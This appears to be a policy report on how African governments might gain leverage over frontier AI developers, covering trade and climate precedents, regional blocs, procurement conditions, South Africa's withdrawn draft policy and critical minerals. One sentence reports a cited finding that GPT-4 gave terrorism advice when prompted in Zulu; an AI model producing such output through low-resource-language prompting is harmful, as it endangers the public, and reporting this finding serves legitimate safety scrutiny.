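The African request for special sessions of the WTO's council on intellectual property was the first of its kind, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO*, and up to 60 developing countries eventually joined the call for a separate declaration. About 50 of them presented a joint paper at the first session, on June 20. Zimbabwe spoke for the African Group, and a Zimbabwean ambassador happened to be chairing the council.

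The governments had prepared well. Oh's *Developing countries call for action on TRIPS at Doha WTO Ministerial Conference* describes how they set out a shared, clause-by-clause reading of the treaty, covering when a government may license a drug without the patent owner's consent and when it may import a cheaper version from abroad. The African Group also asked for more time to introduce drug patents and for a halt to WTO disputes over health measures. Norway was sympathetic. The EU accepted several of the points but preferred softer wording in a preamble, and the United States defended strict patent rules.

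Shortly before the ministers met in Doha that November, the United States made a narrower offer to halt disputes over AIDS drugs for sub-Saharan Africa and give the poorest countries a longer transition. If the African governments had settled for that, Brazil and India would have lost their largest group of allies, but the coalition stayed together. On November 11, the MSF Access Campaign's *TRIPS* (2001) reported that 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries supported a text under which nothing in the treaty would prevent measures to protect public health. Three days later, ministers agreed that the treaty "does not and should not prevent" such measures.

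The poorest countries also got until 2016 to introduce drug patents, but the African Group did not get the general halt to disputes it wanted. Governments used the 2003 decision on importing licensed copies only once in its first six years, for HIV medicine shipped from Canada to Rwanda. The campaign won governments a legal defence they could rely on, but the 2003 export system was too cumbersome to supply much medicine.

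*The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, an article in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, attributes the success to the coalition staying together throughout the negotiations. A senior WTO official quoted in *Global IP Governance and African Coalitions* agreed that the African Group "made a difference". Neither judgement separates the group's contribution from that of Brazil, India and the health campaigners, who had similar aims.

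### Common positions in climate talks

African results in climate talks are more mixed. *AGN meets in Accra to shape Africa’s agenda for COP31, COP32* (Oppong-Ansah, 2026) reports that the common position for 2026 gives priority to finance, immediate help with adapting to climate change, and support for countries after climate disasters, known as "loss and damage". Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund in 2022, after years of pressure from African states, small islands and other developing countries, but by mid-2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it.

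The gap is wider still for finance as a whole. Before the 2024 climate summit in Baku, African negotiators asked for $1.3 trillion a year for developing countries. Rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, less than a quarter of that. The common position helped keep the subject on the agenda and create institutions, which cost donors little, but it could not make donors provide the sum that negotiators had asked for.

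African governments have negotiated both individually and through the bloc since the first climate summit in 1995, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who Speaks for Africa at COP* (2024). The option to negotiate individually makes it easier for a government with unusual interests to stay in the group, but it also lets a donor talk to that government alone.

African states can also stay united for decades without winning anything. Since 2005 the AU has held a common position on reforming the UN Security Council, including a demand for two permanent African seats. The AU Assembly reaffirmed it in February 2026, MyJoyOnline reported, but Africa still has no permanent seat. The permanent members can veto any change to the UN Charter, and African states lack the leverage to make them agree.

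### Whether AI talks offer the same conditions

Because the WTO works by consensus, developing countries at Doha could hold up the new round of trade talks that the EU and the United States hoped to launch. Oh reports that some people suspected at the time that the EU had softened its tone on patents to protect the launch.

AI talks offer little leverage of this kind. The United States and China would lose almost nothing if the UN's Global Dialogue on AI ended without a text. The closest equivalent is the Manchester Compact that Britain wants the G20 to agree in 2027, because the AU and South Africa both have seats and could ask for something in return for their consent. Even there, blocking a safety agreement would mainly hurt the governments that want one and would leave developers as free as before.

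The medicines coalition also benefited from making a modest demand. It wanted only agreement on how to interpret an existing treaty, and no such treaty exists for frontier AI.

Public pressure also made the American position on patents awkward to defend. AIDS was killing millions of people, and in October 2001, after the anthrax attacks, the US government itself threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic. AI campaigners have no example as stark, but safety failures in African languages are easy to explain. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) cites evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a delegation would need to cite fresh tests of current ones.

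African governments also had similar interests in the earlier cases. Nearly all of them bought patented medicines, and few had drug companies to protect. On climate, an interview in Dialogue Earth describes African countries' vulnerabilities as "almost the same". Their interests diverge more on AI, because several governments compete to host data centres and research offices, which a developer can build in only a few places.

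African governments could provide their own continuity in AI negotiations by sending the same officials to each session of the Global Dialogue. Those officials would at least know what other delegations had promised the year before. Climate negotiators meet every year, and AU ECOSOCC's *An African Guide to Climate Negotiations* (2025) gives newcomers a record of earlier outcomes and decisions. There is less preparation for AI negotiations. UNECA planned a consultation to produce African policy messages for the Dialogue's first session in July 2026, and the Peace and Security Council has encouraged a network of national AI centres that could help Africa present a common position.

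### How a bloc breaks

A company can avoid making a concession to a united group by winning over enough members that the rest can no longer harm it more than the concession would.

#### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a supplier earns $10 million in each of five states. The states jointly demand a concession that would cost it $35 million, and threaten to exclude it if it refuses. The supplier is certain that any state still in the bloc will carry out the threat.

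| States holding together | Supplier's loss if they exclude it | Better choice for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Five | $50 million | Concede |
| Four | $40 million | Concede |
| Three | $30 million | Refuse |

The demand succeeds only if at least four of the five states hold together, so the supplier can defeat it by making separate deals with two of them. Conceding would cost the supplier $35 million, while being excluded by the other three states would cost it $30 million. It could therefore spend almost $5 million on the two deals, or nearly $2.5 million per state, and still lose less than by conceding. Each state might receive this as a training centre, perhaps, or free cloud services. If the other three give up once they see that the demand has failed, the supplier loses only what it spent on the deals.

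If one government settles, the other four can still win the concession. The government that settled may then have both its payment and a share in the concession, if the concession is something like a public incident report that anyone can read. If a second government settles, the demand fails. A government that suspects two of its neighbours are about to settle therefore has good reason to settle before them, because a state left in the broken bloc either backs down in public or loses the service and gains nothing.

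Doubt about the threat makes the bloc more fragile. If the supplier thinks the states are only 80% likely to carry it out, its expected loss is $40 million with all five states in the bloc and $32 million with four. One departure is then enough to make the threat fail.

Governments could guard against this by recruiting more members than they need. With seven states in the bloc, the supplier would have to win over four, and the same $5 million would come to only $1.25 million each. The governments could also agree that no state would exclude the supplier until at least four had passed the necessary rules, much as the AfCFTA took effect only after 22 ratifications. That would keep any government from having to exclude the supplier alone, although it could still take the supplier's money.

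### The record on minerals

Mineral diplomacy suggests that African governments are tempted to negotiate separately. African countries signed about 100 bilateral and multilateral agreements between 2019 and 2023, according to an Africa Policy Research Institute count cited in ISS African Futures' *Africa has critical minerals but needs a unified strategy*. The agreements differ widely in their criteria, and many are not public. Because the count includes multilateral deals, it doesn't show how many governments negotiated alone, but it shows how much bargaining took place outside any common framework.

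The AU has a strategy for these minerals, and leaders regularly call for unity. But Mene said in Davos that governments still negotiate with outside partners on their own. He wanted common principles for those talks but said, "We are not there yet."

*Fragmented Leverage*, from the newsletter cafradar, attributes African governments' tendency to negotiate separately to their immediate needs. Many are short of foreign currency and deep in debt. A foreign partner can offer a railway or a loan now, while negotiating together might bring better terms years later. In 2008 a Chinese agreement with the Democratic Republic of Congo reportedly tied about $6 billion in financing to mining and infrastructure. The United States has committed a loan of up to $553 million to a railway and port in Angola that serve the same mining region, and in 2026 it signed separate mineral frameworks with Guinea and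 Morocco, among others. Congo also acted alone when it restricted cobalt exports. The newsletter argues that outside powers can replace most African producers individually but could not replace all of them at once.

Brookings' *Strength in numbers* (2025) also finds that separate deals can leave countries worse off than they need to be. It suggests that each government appoint a senior minerals envoy, that the envoys meet in a committee under the AU, and that countries make their licensing rules more consistent with one another.

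Separate deals can be reasonable, however. A government that badly needs a railway may be right to take one now, and it can play Washington and Beijing off against each other without waiting for its neighbours. Cafradar accepts that bilateral deals are unavoidable because states' needs differ, and objects mainly when they replace a collective strategy.

African states would probably find it harder to hold a common position on AI rules than on mineral prices. A higher mineral price brings revenue to every government that holds out for it, while the benefit of a safer model is spread over the whole world and can't be entered in a national budget. A developer can also offer a single government a research office at modest cost. Kenya broke no common position when it signed its declaration with Anthropic in September 2026, because the AU had not finished drafting one. But a company that already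 has such partnerships will find it easier to negotiate country by country if a bloc ever forms.

### Smaller groupings

A smaller group has fewer governments to keep in agreement, and some regional organisations have legal powers that the AU lacks. Several have begun working on AI since 2025, but so far they have produced advice, declarations and drafts.

#### The Africa AI Council

The Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, companies and international organisations that grew out of a 2013 summit in Kigali. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reported that the alliance's steering committee endorsed the plan for the Council in Kigali in 2025. The alliance's board formally set up the Council that November. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board, which includes 42 heads of state, so the Council has good access to leaders.

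The Africa AI Council's job is to make recommendations, according to the press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). It cannot bind governments or companies. Seven of its 15 members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members include senior employees of Google and Microsoft. These employees may well be useful on skills or infrastructure, but a bloc could hardly plan its demands to Google and Microsoft in front of the companies' own staff.

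Wiaterek and colleagues, writing before the members were chosen, expected the Council to avoid positions that lean heavily on regulation. They recommended that it set up an expert working group on AI safety to develop a single regional stance and represent the Council abroad, followed by a permanent task force. When the Council first met in person, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona in early 2026, a Smart Africa director spoke of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*), but none of that amounts to a negotiating mandate.

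#### The West African guidelines

In July 2026 Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal adopted joint guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* that the advocacy organisation Niyel led the work and announced the guidelines on July 6, during the UN's Global Dialogue. Directors-general from the six digital ministries helped draft them, along with researchers and technical experts. British and Canadian public bodies supported the project.

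The guidelines contain seven principles, including transparency and digital sovereignty, and five areas of work, including data governance and training. AI4D, the programme that backed the project, describes them in *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* as a reference framework and a starting point for national strategies and laws. In ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026), Senegal similarly presented them as a framework that the six governments had developed with research and regional institutions. Such guidance does not legally bind developers or governments.

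National parliaments could give it force, but they have only begun to look at the subject. In September, members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal met in Dakar to compare their existing laws with regional frameworks. Aliou Sène, a committee chair in Senegal's National Assembly, told them they had to understand AI before legislating on it, according to allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

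The West African Economic and Monetary Union may offer a quicker way. All of the six except Guinea belong to it, and it is a customs union as well as a currency union. Its ministers can pass regulations that apply directly in every member state, so they could in principle adopt a common rule on incident notices without separate votes in each parliament. ECOWAS, the larger regional organisation, is less suitable for the six because Mali and Burkina Faso left it in January 2025.

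Two wider West African texts are weaker still. Parliamentarians from ten countries adopted a declaration on digital governance in Abuja in May 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Parliamentary Declaration on Digital Governance in West Africa*, 2025), but their signatures cannot commit their parliaments. That November, digital ministers from West and Central Africa set a goal of harmonised frameworks for AI, data and cybersecurity by 2030 (World Bank, 2025). This is a political target, and 2030 is a long way off by the AI industry's standards.

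#### The East African Community

The eight-member East African Community has gone furthest towards a regional policy. Its ministers adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali on April 1, 2026 (Benamara, 2026, *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*). They promised a regional AI fund, and systems trained on East African data, stored in the region and governed by local institutions (Kampala Post, *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*). A strategy for 2026 to 2031 has passed a validation stage (ITWeb Africa, *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*). In mid-November a draft was still before ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

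The declaration is a political promise, but the Community could turn parts of it into law. It has a legislative assembly, whose acts bind the member states once their heads of state assent. It is also a customs union, and its members include Kenya, which belongs to the testing network, and Congo, which has cobalt. On paper, no other African grouping combines so many of the assets relevant to this debate. But Congo and Rwanda, both members, have been on opposite sides of the war in eastern Congo, so it is hard to imagine them holding a joint position against a foreign company.

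The Community's trade talks with the EU also show that a customs union can split. Its members finished negotiating a joint agreement in 2014, but only Kenya and Rwanda signed it. Most of the others already had duty-free access to Europe because they were among the world's poorest countries, so they had little to gain. Kenya was too rich to qualify and would have faced tariffs, so it made its own agreement with the EU, which took effect in 2024. An AI bloc could split in the same way if one member depended on a foreign developer's services much more than its neighbours did.

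## Setting conditions on market access and public contracts

A government can decide what its ministries buy and who may build a data centre on its land without its neighbours' consent. It can attach market-access conditions to both, which are requirements a company must meet before it may sell, operate or win public contracts in the country. *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney, 2026) argues that several African governments already have good rules on data and automated decisions but lack the power to make foreign suppliers obey them. Sidney suggests that this power could come from market access, the volume of public purchases, control over infrastructure and data, and the capacity to audit and penalise companies.

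### Five instruments

A ministry that uses a frontier model may deal with up to three companies. The developer trains the model. A hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon that runs very large cloud data centres, rents out the computers that run the model. A reseller, often a local software firm, builds the model into a product. Google is both a developer and a hyperscaler, but many companies have only one role. A condition can only make a company do what is in its power.

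| Instrument | Model developer | Hyperscaler | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Share test results, report incidents, support named languages | Keep usage records, store public data locally | Name the model it uses, obtain the developer's consent to the same duties |
| Cloud and data centre licences | Little, unless it runs the site | Secure the machines, report very large computing jobs, check customers | Little, unless it runs the site |
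| Investment approvals | Fund local testing when it opens an office | Reserve capacity for local users, train staff | Rarely relevant |
| Tax terms | Test or do research locally in return for a credit | Share capacity or data in return for a lower bill | Hire and train locally in return for a credit |
| Local hosting rules | Supply a version that runs in the country | Store or process data there | Choose a host that complies |

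Procurement is usually the quickest of these tools to use, because a ministry can write a requirement into a tender without waiting for parliament. The ministry might ask for safety test results in Hausa, notice of serious incidents within three days, and the right to take its data elsewhere when the contract ends. If it buys through a reseller, it should ask for the developer's written acceptance of the same duties, because the reseller can promise only what its own contract allows. These terms cover only what the state buys, not what banks or private citizens use.

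A data centre licence also covers private customers, and a regulator can suspend it. But it applies only to sites inside the country, so it does not bind a developer that serves Lagos from Ireland.

Governments have their best chance to attach conditions to an investment before construction starts, when the company wants land, permits and a power connection. If a government offers favourable tax terms in return for conditions, it bears the cost. For example, a tax credit of $2 million a year would persuade a developer to run language tests that cost it $1.5 million, but the treasury would lose $2 million a year in revenue.

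Local hosting rules give regulators machines they can inspect. An adviser told the news site Rest of World, in a report republished by iAfrica, that many governments lean towards a compromise in which data stays in the country but foreign data centres process it. Even countries with their own data centres may depend on outside companies, however. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute said some North African countries had built data centres and then hired such companies to manage them, which risked tying the countries to those suppliers.

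South Africa has used such conditions before. Its Black Economic Empowerment code for the technology sector rewards companies for black ownership and for training black people, partly by helping them win public contracts. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, names the code among the policies behind the growth of South African telecoms. The code influenced ownership and training, both of which a company can change in one country without redesigning its product.

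### What African markets are worth

There is little public data on AI subscribers and revenue in Africa, so this rough estimate starts from India. The think tank ORF (2026) reports that OpenAI has around 100 million users in India, its second-largest market. Suppose a developer had the same number across Africa, which is probably generous because fewer than four in ten Africans were online in 2024. Suppose also that 2% of these users pay $5 to $20 a month, or $60 to $240 a year. For the growth case, suppose the number of users triples and 5% pay.

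| | Users | Share who pay | Revenue at $60 a year | Revenue at $240 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 million | 2% | $120 million | $480 million |
| Growth case | 300 million | 5% | $900 million | $3.6 billion |

If the developer gives the growth case a one-in-four chance and otherwise expects no change, its expected revenue would be between $315 million and $1.26 billion a year, more than half of which it does not yet earn. A government's threat to that future revenue is credible only if the company believes an exclusion would last, which is doubtful when the next minister could lift it.

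A single country is worth much less to a developer. If South Africans provided a quarter of present African revenue, the developer would earn $30 million to $120 million a year from them. If it left, it would save the cost of serving them, so at a profit margin of 40% it would lose only $12 million to $48 million a year in profit. Free users reduce the loss further, unless advertising covers the cost of serving them. On these figures, a developer might well agree to report incidents or test its model in Zulu to stay in South Africa, but it would not delay a major release.

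Cloud companies have more to lose, because they also sell storage and ordinary computing. One analysis valued South Africa's data centre market, the largest in Africa, at $2.16 billion in 2024. If a tenth of that related to frontier AI, suppliers would together have $216 million at stake. By comparison, ORF puts the largest cloud companies' worldwide spending in 2026 at $600 billion to $750 billion. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) gives Africa's share of global data centre capacity as 0.6%.

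ORF warns that a large number of users does not in itself give a market power, because companies earn more per user in North America and Europe. But it expects growth to give developers a reason to adapt their products to local languages and costs. That should make it easier for African states to get companies to agree to language tests, since a company that wants African customers needs its model to work in their languages anyway.

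### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa is probably the African country best placed to set conditions. Adams, a South African researcher in AI law, argues in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (2026) that the country has more leverage over AI than any other on the continent because of its data centre market, its platinum-group metals and its relationships with large cloud providers. Adams complains that foreign companies are nevertheless investing there on ordinary commercial terms.

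Foreign technology companies are making investments that are large for South Africa. Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) by the end of 2027, on top of an earlier 20.4 billion. Amazon announced plans in 2023 to invest 30.4 billion rand in its South African cloud, according to Polity (2026). Nkomfe (2026) reports that Google announced further investments at a summit in Johannesburg in July 2026. The Chinese company Huawei runs three data centres in South Africa and has built much of the country's fibre network. But Microsoft's $300 million, spread over several years, is about 0.05% of what the largest cloud companies will spend worldwide in 2026.

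On April 10, 2026, the government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment. The 86-page draft proposed a regulatory authority, an AI safety institute and an ombudsperson, among other bodies. It would have required foreign AI providers to meet "local accountability standards", which it did not define. It also said that some highly capable models present unpredictable risks and need their own regulatory thresholds, but it did not set any.

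The draft took no clear position on foreign infrastructure. It recommended partnerships with international cloud providers, then added "a contrary view" that relying on them could compromise sensitive data. It called for plans to reduce South Africa's dependence on American and Chinese hardware. It also proposed favourable energy terms for local data centres, without specifying what their owners should do in return.

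Adams hoped the government would use the five provisions marked "OPTION", which the department had left unresolved. Three offered different styles of regulation: broad principles instead of detailed rules, "guardrails" within which organisations could adopt new technology, and a "Just AI" approach aimed at reducing inequality. Another allowed for legislation in some sectors, starting with AI applications rather than the underlying models. The last would have required a licence to deploy high-risk AI, which could have become a condition of market access. But none of the five set terms for investors, so the department could have settled them all without asking Microsoft or Huawei for anything.

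#### The invented citations

The draft policy lasted 16 days. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news outlet News24 found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. On April 26 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June.

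Malatsi appointed seven independent experts to review the text. An official told members of parliament that the panel only advises Malatsi and the department does the redrafting (ITWeb). In May the department expected to send a new version to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027 (TechCentral, 2026). By late October it had given its drafters until November 30 and postponed the cabinet stage until as late as March 2027, with public comment after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*).

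Parliament has not seen much of the new text either. In November, officials told its communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on the redraft, and the members considered a dedicated AI Act instead (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

The delay matters for bargaining because companies keep building in the meantime. If cabinet approves the text in March 2027 and the public again gets 60 days to comment, the government could not settle the policy before about June, six months before Microsoft's current spending plan ends. It would then still have to write any binding rules.

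### Adams's minimum terms

Adams supports a set of proposals that the department received during its consultation. The main one would set mandatory minimum terms for foreign investments of more than 500 million rand (about $30 million) in computing infrastructure. Others would require companies to report their computing use once it passes a threshold, and direct the safety institute to monitor the build-up of AI capabilities. Adams also wants technology transfer and guarantees that South Africa will keep control of its data.

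Adams draws on a framework from GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, to set out the duties of cloud companies. The companies would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training data, record how customers use their machines, check that customers meet safety standards, and restrict access for those who don't.

The threshold would cover the big projects, since Microsoft's current plan is nearly 11 times that amount and Amazon's is about 61 times. But a company could stay under it by dividing a project into phases of 400 million rand, so the rule would have to add up related investments over several years.

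The proposal gives mixed answers to the five questions set out earlier:

| Question | Answer for South Africa |
|---|---|
| Does the target need the asset? | Hyperscalers want local sites to serve local customers, but developers do not need them to train frontier models |
| Can it find a substitute? | Largely, by serving customers from abroad or building in another African country |
| Does the sender control the asset? | Yes for permits, power connections and public contracts, but several departments share the powers |
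| Can the sender bear the cost? | Better than most African states, though it would put investment and jobs at risk |
| Can it tie the asset to AI rules? | For conduct inside its data centres, yes; for how developers build and test models, only weakly |

The government's enthusiasm for investment makes its threat less believable. President Cyril Ramaphosa praised growing investor confidence in the digital economy in his July newsletter, and a company that reads it will doubt he would turn away 5.4 billion rand over a reporting rule. African governments also compete with one another to become AI hubs, as Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told Rest of World.

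It is harder to judge when a government should set its conditions. Adams thinks a government can renegotiate very little once a company has built its infrastructure. The opposite view has some merit, because a company cannot move a finished data centre and has more to lose if it leaves. But by then ministries and banks may depend on the service, and the company can stop expanding. South Africa would probably do best to write its conditions into the original approval and reserve the right to review them whenever the company wants more land or power.

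The link to frontier AI is the weakest part of the plan. Microsoft can report what happens on its South African machines, but it doesn't decide how OpenAI tests its models. Developers train frontier models at far larger sites elsewhere, so a reporting threshold in South Africa would probably capture no frontier training. The rule could still help detect misuse by customers or the theft of a model.

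#### When the investor sets the conditions

In Kenya, the companies made the demands. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, which would cost more than $1 billion and support a new Microsoft cloud region. According to iAfrica, the companies wanted the government to commit to buying computing capacity, and the project stalled when the government hesitated. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) also points to power supply and policy direction, so the purchase commitment may only partly explain the delay.

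By August 2026 the project was on hold. In September Microsoft gave its top East African post to a specialist in government relations (Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). A month later it reportedly told staff at its Nairobi development centre that it was closing the engineering operations there (Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). The two decisions may be unconnected, but both suggest that Microsoft does not need a large presence in Kenya.

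The Kenyan government may have been right to refuse, since a long purchase commitment would make it pay for capacity even if ministries didn't need it. But the companies wanted that commitment badly enough to hold up a billion-dollar project for it. A government willing to sign one should ask for something in return, such as incident reports or cheap access for local researchers.

### Rivalry between American and Chinese suppliers

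A South African ministry can credibly threaten to leave an American supplier because a Chinese one is already in the country. In 2025 a Huawei executive pitched African technology companies a package that combined models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with Huawei's cloud and storage. Adams cites a Bloomberg report that the package was more than 90% cheaper in some cases.

At that discount, a service that costs $1 million a year would cost less than $100,000. Even if the ministry spent $300,000 to move its data and retrain staff, it would save about $600,000 in the first year. The American supplier would then have to cut its price or offer something else of value. But the discount applies only to some cases, and a cheaper model isn't worth buying if it does the job badly.

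There is much less evidence on which models African developers choose. ORF reports that Chinese companies lead the market for open-weight models. But Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute told Rest of World that several open-source African AI projects receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, opened an AI computing centre in South Africa with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Price is clearly not the only consideration, and grants and existing cloud contracts probably matter too. Many projects do not disclose what infrastructure they use, so their dependence on China or the United States is hard to measure.

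Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, advises governments to spread their AI infrastructure among several suppliers from different regions. Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. Okolo also cites estimates that Chinese companies pay for about ten times more new electricity generation on the continent than the United States does, and that they do so in 15 countries, compared with three for the United States. The United Arab Emirates is a possible third partner, having announced a $1 billion plan for AI in Africa, but it is not fully independent. According to ORF, its large data centre projects depend on American chips and operators.

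Competition between suppliers is more likely to lower prices than to make models safer. If a ministry chooses on price alone, the supplier that spends least on testing has an advantage. To get suppliers to compete on safety as well, the ministry has to reward it in the tender, perhaps by giving 20 points out of 100 for independent test results and incident reporting. A slightly more expensive supplier might then agree to independent testing and incident reporting to win the contract.

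### What open-weight models change

Adams describes three futures for South Africa: DeepSeek models on Huawei's infrastructure, closed American models, or open-weight models that run locally under South African rules. Adams prefers the last, which would let the country keep control of its data and keep using a model whatever its developer later decided. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict its most capable models to Americans, a ministry abroad that ran a downloaded model could have kept using it.

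An open-weight model also gives a buyer a better alternative to a closed service. Suppose a closed service is worth $20 million a year to a government and costs $12 million, leaving a benefit of $8 million. With no alternative, the government would lose all $8 million by excluding the supplier. If it could instead run an open-weight model worth $15 million a year for $9 million, including computers and staff, it would keep a benefit of $6 million and lose only $2 million. The supplier would then be more likely to believe a threat to exclude it. The most it could charge before the government was better off switching would also fall from $20 million to $14 million.

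These savings depend on having the computers and people to run the model. Local hosting also leaves a country dependent on foreign chips, as noted in the South African draft.

The developer of an open-weight model is harder to hold to conditions, however. It may have no contract with the government and earn nothing when a ministry runs a downloaded copy, so it would lose little if the government stopped using the model. It also cannot recall copies or prevent others from removing their safety training. A government can still require the local host to test the model, keep records and report incidents. It also has some leverage over a developer that sells a paid version, as DeepSeek does through partners such as Huawei, but the developer could give up those sales and the free copies would remain in circulation.

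An open-weight model makes it easier for a government to bargain with a closed American developer, but the government may have almost no leverage over the developer that released the model.

### Better terms or a different model

A buyer has a fair chance of winning a discount, a local data centre or a training programme, because a supplier can grant any of these to one customer without changing the model or affecting other customers. To influence the rules for frontier AI, however, a government would have to change how a developer builds or tests a model for everyone.

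The African deals described here are commercial. Anthropic's partnership with Rwanda offers training and help with public services, and iAfrica mentions no change to how the company develops or tests its models. A researcher it quotes thought the deal mainly gave Anthropic an easy way to pass the cost of adoption to someone else. The Kenyan dispute was over how much computing the government would buy. Adams writes that no African government has meaningfully shaped the terms of access to closed American models.

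A contract with one country could change a model for everyone, depending on how the developer chose to comply. Suppose a health ministry's tests find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili. The developer could add a filter for that ministry, which would cost the developer little but help nobody else. Or it could correct the fault when it trains the next version, which would benefit Swahili speakers everywhere. A ministry that wants the second result has to ask for it, for example by requiring the developer to repeat the tests on its ordinary public model and publish the results.

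That would cost more, and one ministry's business may not be enough to pay for it. Suppose the tests and repairs cost $12 million and the developer earns $3 million in profit on each government contract. The developer would refuse one government, but if five governments put the same clause in their tenders, it would have $15 million at stake and should agree. Sidney recommends shared procurement standards of this kind. They would work best where neighbouring countries share a language, because the developer could run one set of tests for all of them.

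## Checking whether AI hardware depends on African minerals

Minerals seem to give African states more bargaining power than customers do, because African countries dominate the mining of several metals that electronics makers use. In a March 2026 article in the Daily Maverick, Mbali Hlophe, a member of South Africa's Gauteng provincial legislature, listed cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo, platinum-group metals from South Africa, lithium from Zimbabwe and graphite from Mozambique, and wrote that "without these materials, the global AI supply chain collapses." The article proposes that African governments make access to the minerals conditional on international AI safety standards, transparency and technology transfer.

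AI hardware contains these minerals, but the supply chain would collapse only if manufacturers needed African minerals in particular and had no other supplier, material or stock to fall back on. Graphite does not meet that condition. It is used mainly in batteries, and Africa mines only about a tenth of the world total, according to an African Development Bank estimate that Besada cites in *Critical Minerals in the Crosshairs of US–China Rivalry*.

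### Uses, shares and substitutes

Six other metals are more closely connected to chips, servers, data storage or power supply. Most of the shares below come from US Geological Survey estimates for 2025. The refined cobalt figure comes from the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), and the ruthenium figures come from IPA's *PGM Fact Sheet Ruthenium* (2026), which the platinum industry's trade association commissioned.

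| Metal | Use in AI hardware or its power supply | African share of mining | African share of refining | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Backup batteries, thin layers in some chips, gas turbines | Congo alone 73% | Below 5% | Cobalt-free batteries; nickel alloys or ceramics in jet engines |
| Tantalum | Capacitors, memory chips, turbine blades | About 85% | No figure, probably small | Aluminium, ceramic or niobium capacitors |
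| Platinum | Hard disks, chip coatings, tools for making circuit-board glass | About 81% | Large | Other platinum-group metals, with some loss of efficiency |
| Ruthenium | Hard disks, resistors, very fine chip wiring | South Africa alone over 90% | Large | Newer disks that need less; other metals in contacts |
| Copper | Wiring, power equipment, cooling | Congo and Zambia 18% | Congo and Zambia 11% | Aluminium, optical fibre |
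| Germanium | Optical fibre, some chips | No reliable figure | None recorded | Silicon or gallium arsenide in some electronics |

Refining matters as much as mining, because a battery or chip factory cannot use ore. Besada describes Chinese refining as a chokepoint between African mines and the world's manufacturers. China has about 72% of processing capacity for the main energy minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *Africa's mineral export bans are only the opening bid* (Adegoke, 2026). The agency estimates that refining capacity outside the established centres costs from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

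Adegoke sees an opportunity in those costs. Governments in North America, Europe and Asia increasingly accept higher prices for minerals that have not passed through China, so an African state with a refinery would have something to offer them. But that leverage is still in the future, and for most of these metals African governments control only the first step in the supply chain today.

### How much cobalt AI could use

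Very little cobalt goes into the servers that train the most advanced AI, although Hlophe describes it travelling there from hand-dug Congolese tunnels. The Cobalt Institute puts world demand in 2025 at 276,000 tonnes. Of this, electric vehicles took 113,000 tonnes, portable electronics such as phones and laptops took 93,000, and superalloys, which keep their strength at very high temperatures, took 20,000.

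The Cobalt Institute gives no separate figure for AI, but its categories are detailed enough to set an upper bound. This bound assumes that AI took all the cobalt in every category that could include data centres or chips.

| Step | Tonnes of cobalt | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|
| Count all stationary batteries as data centre batteries | 6,200 | 2.2% |
| Count all minor industrial uses (6% of 57,000 tonnes) as chip manufacture | 3,400 | 1.2% |
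| **Upper bound for data centre batteries and chips** | **9,600** | **3.5%** |
| Count all superalloys outside aviation (20,000 minus 11,500 tonnes) as gas turbines for data centres | 8,500 | 3.1% |
| **Upper bound with gas turbines** | **18,100** | **6.6%** |

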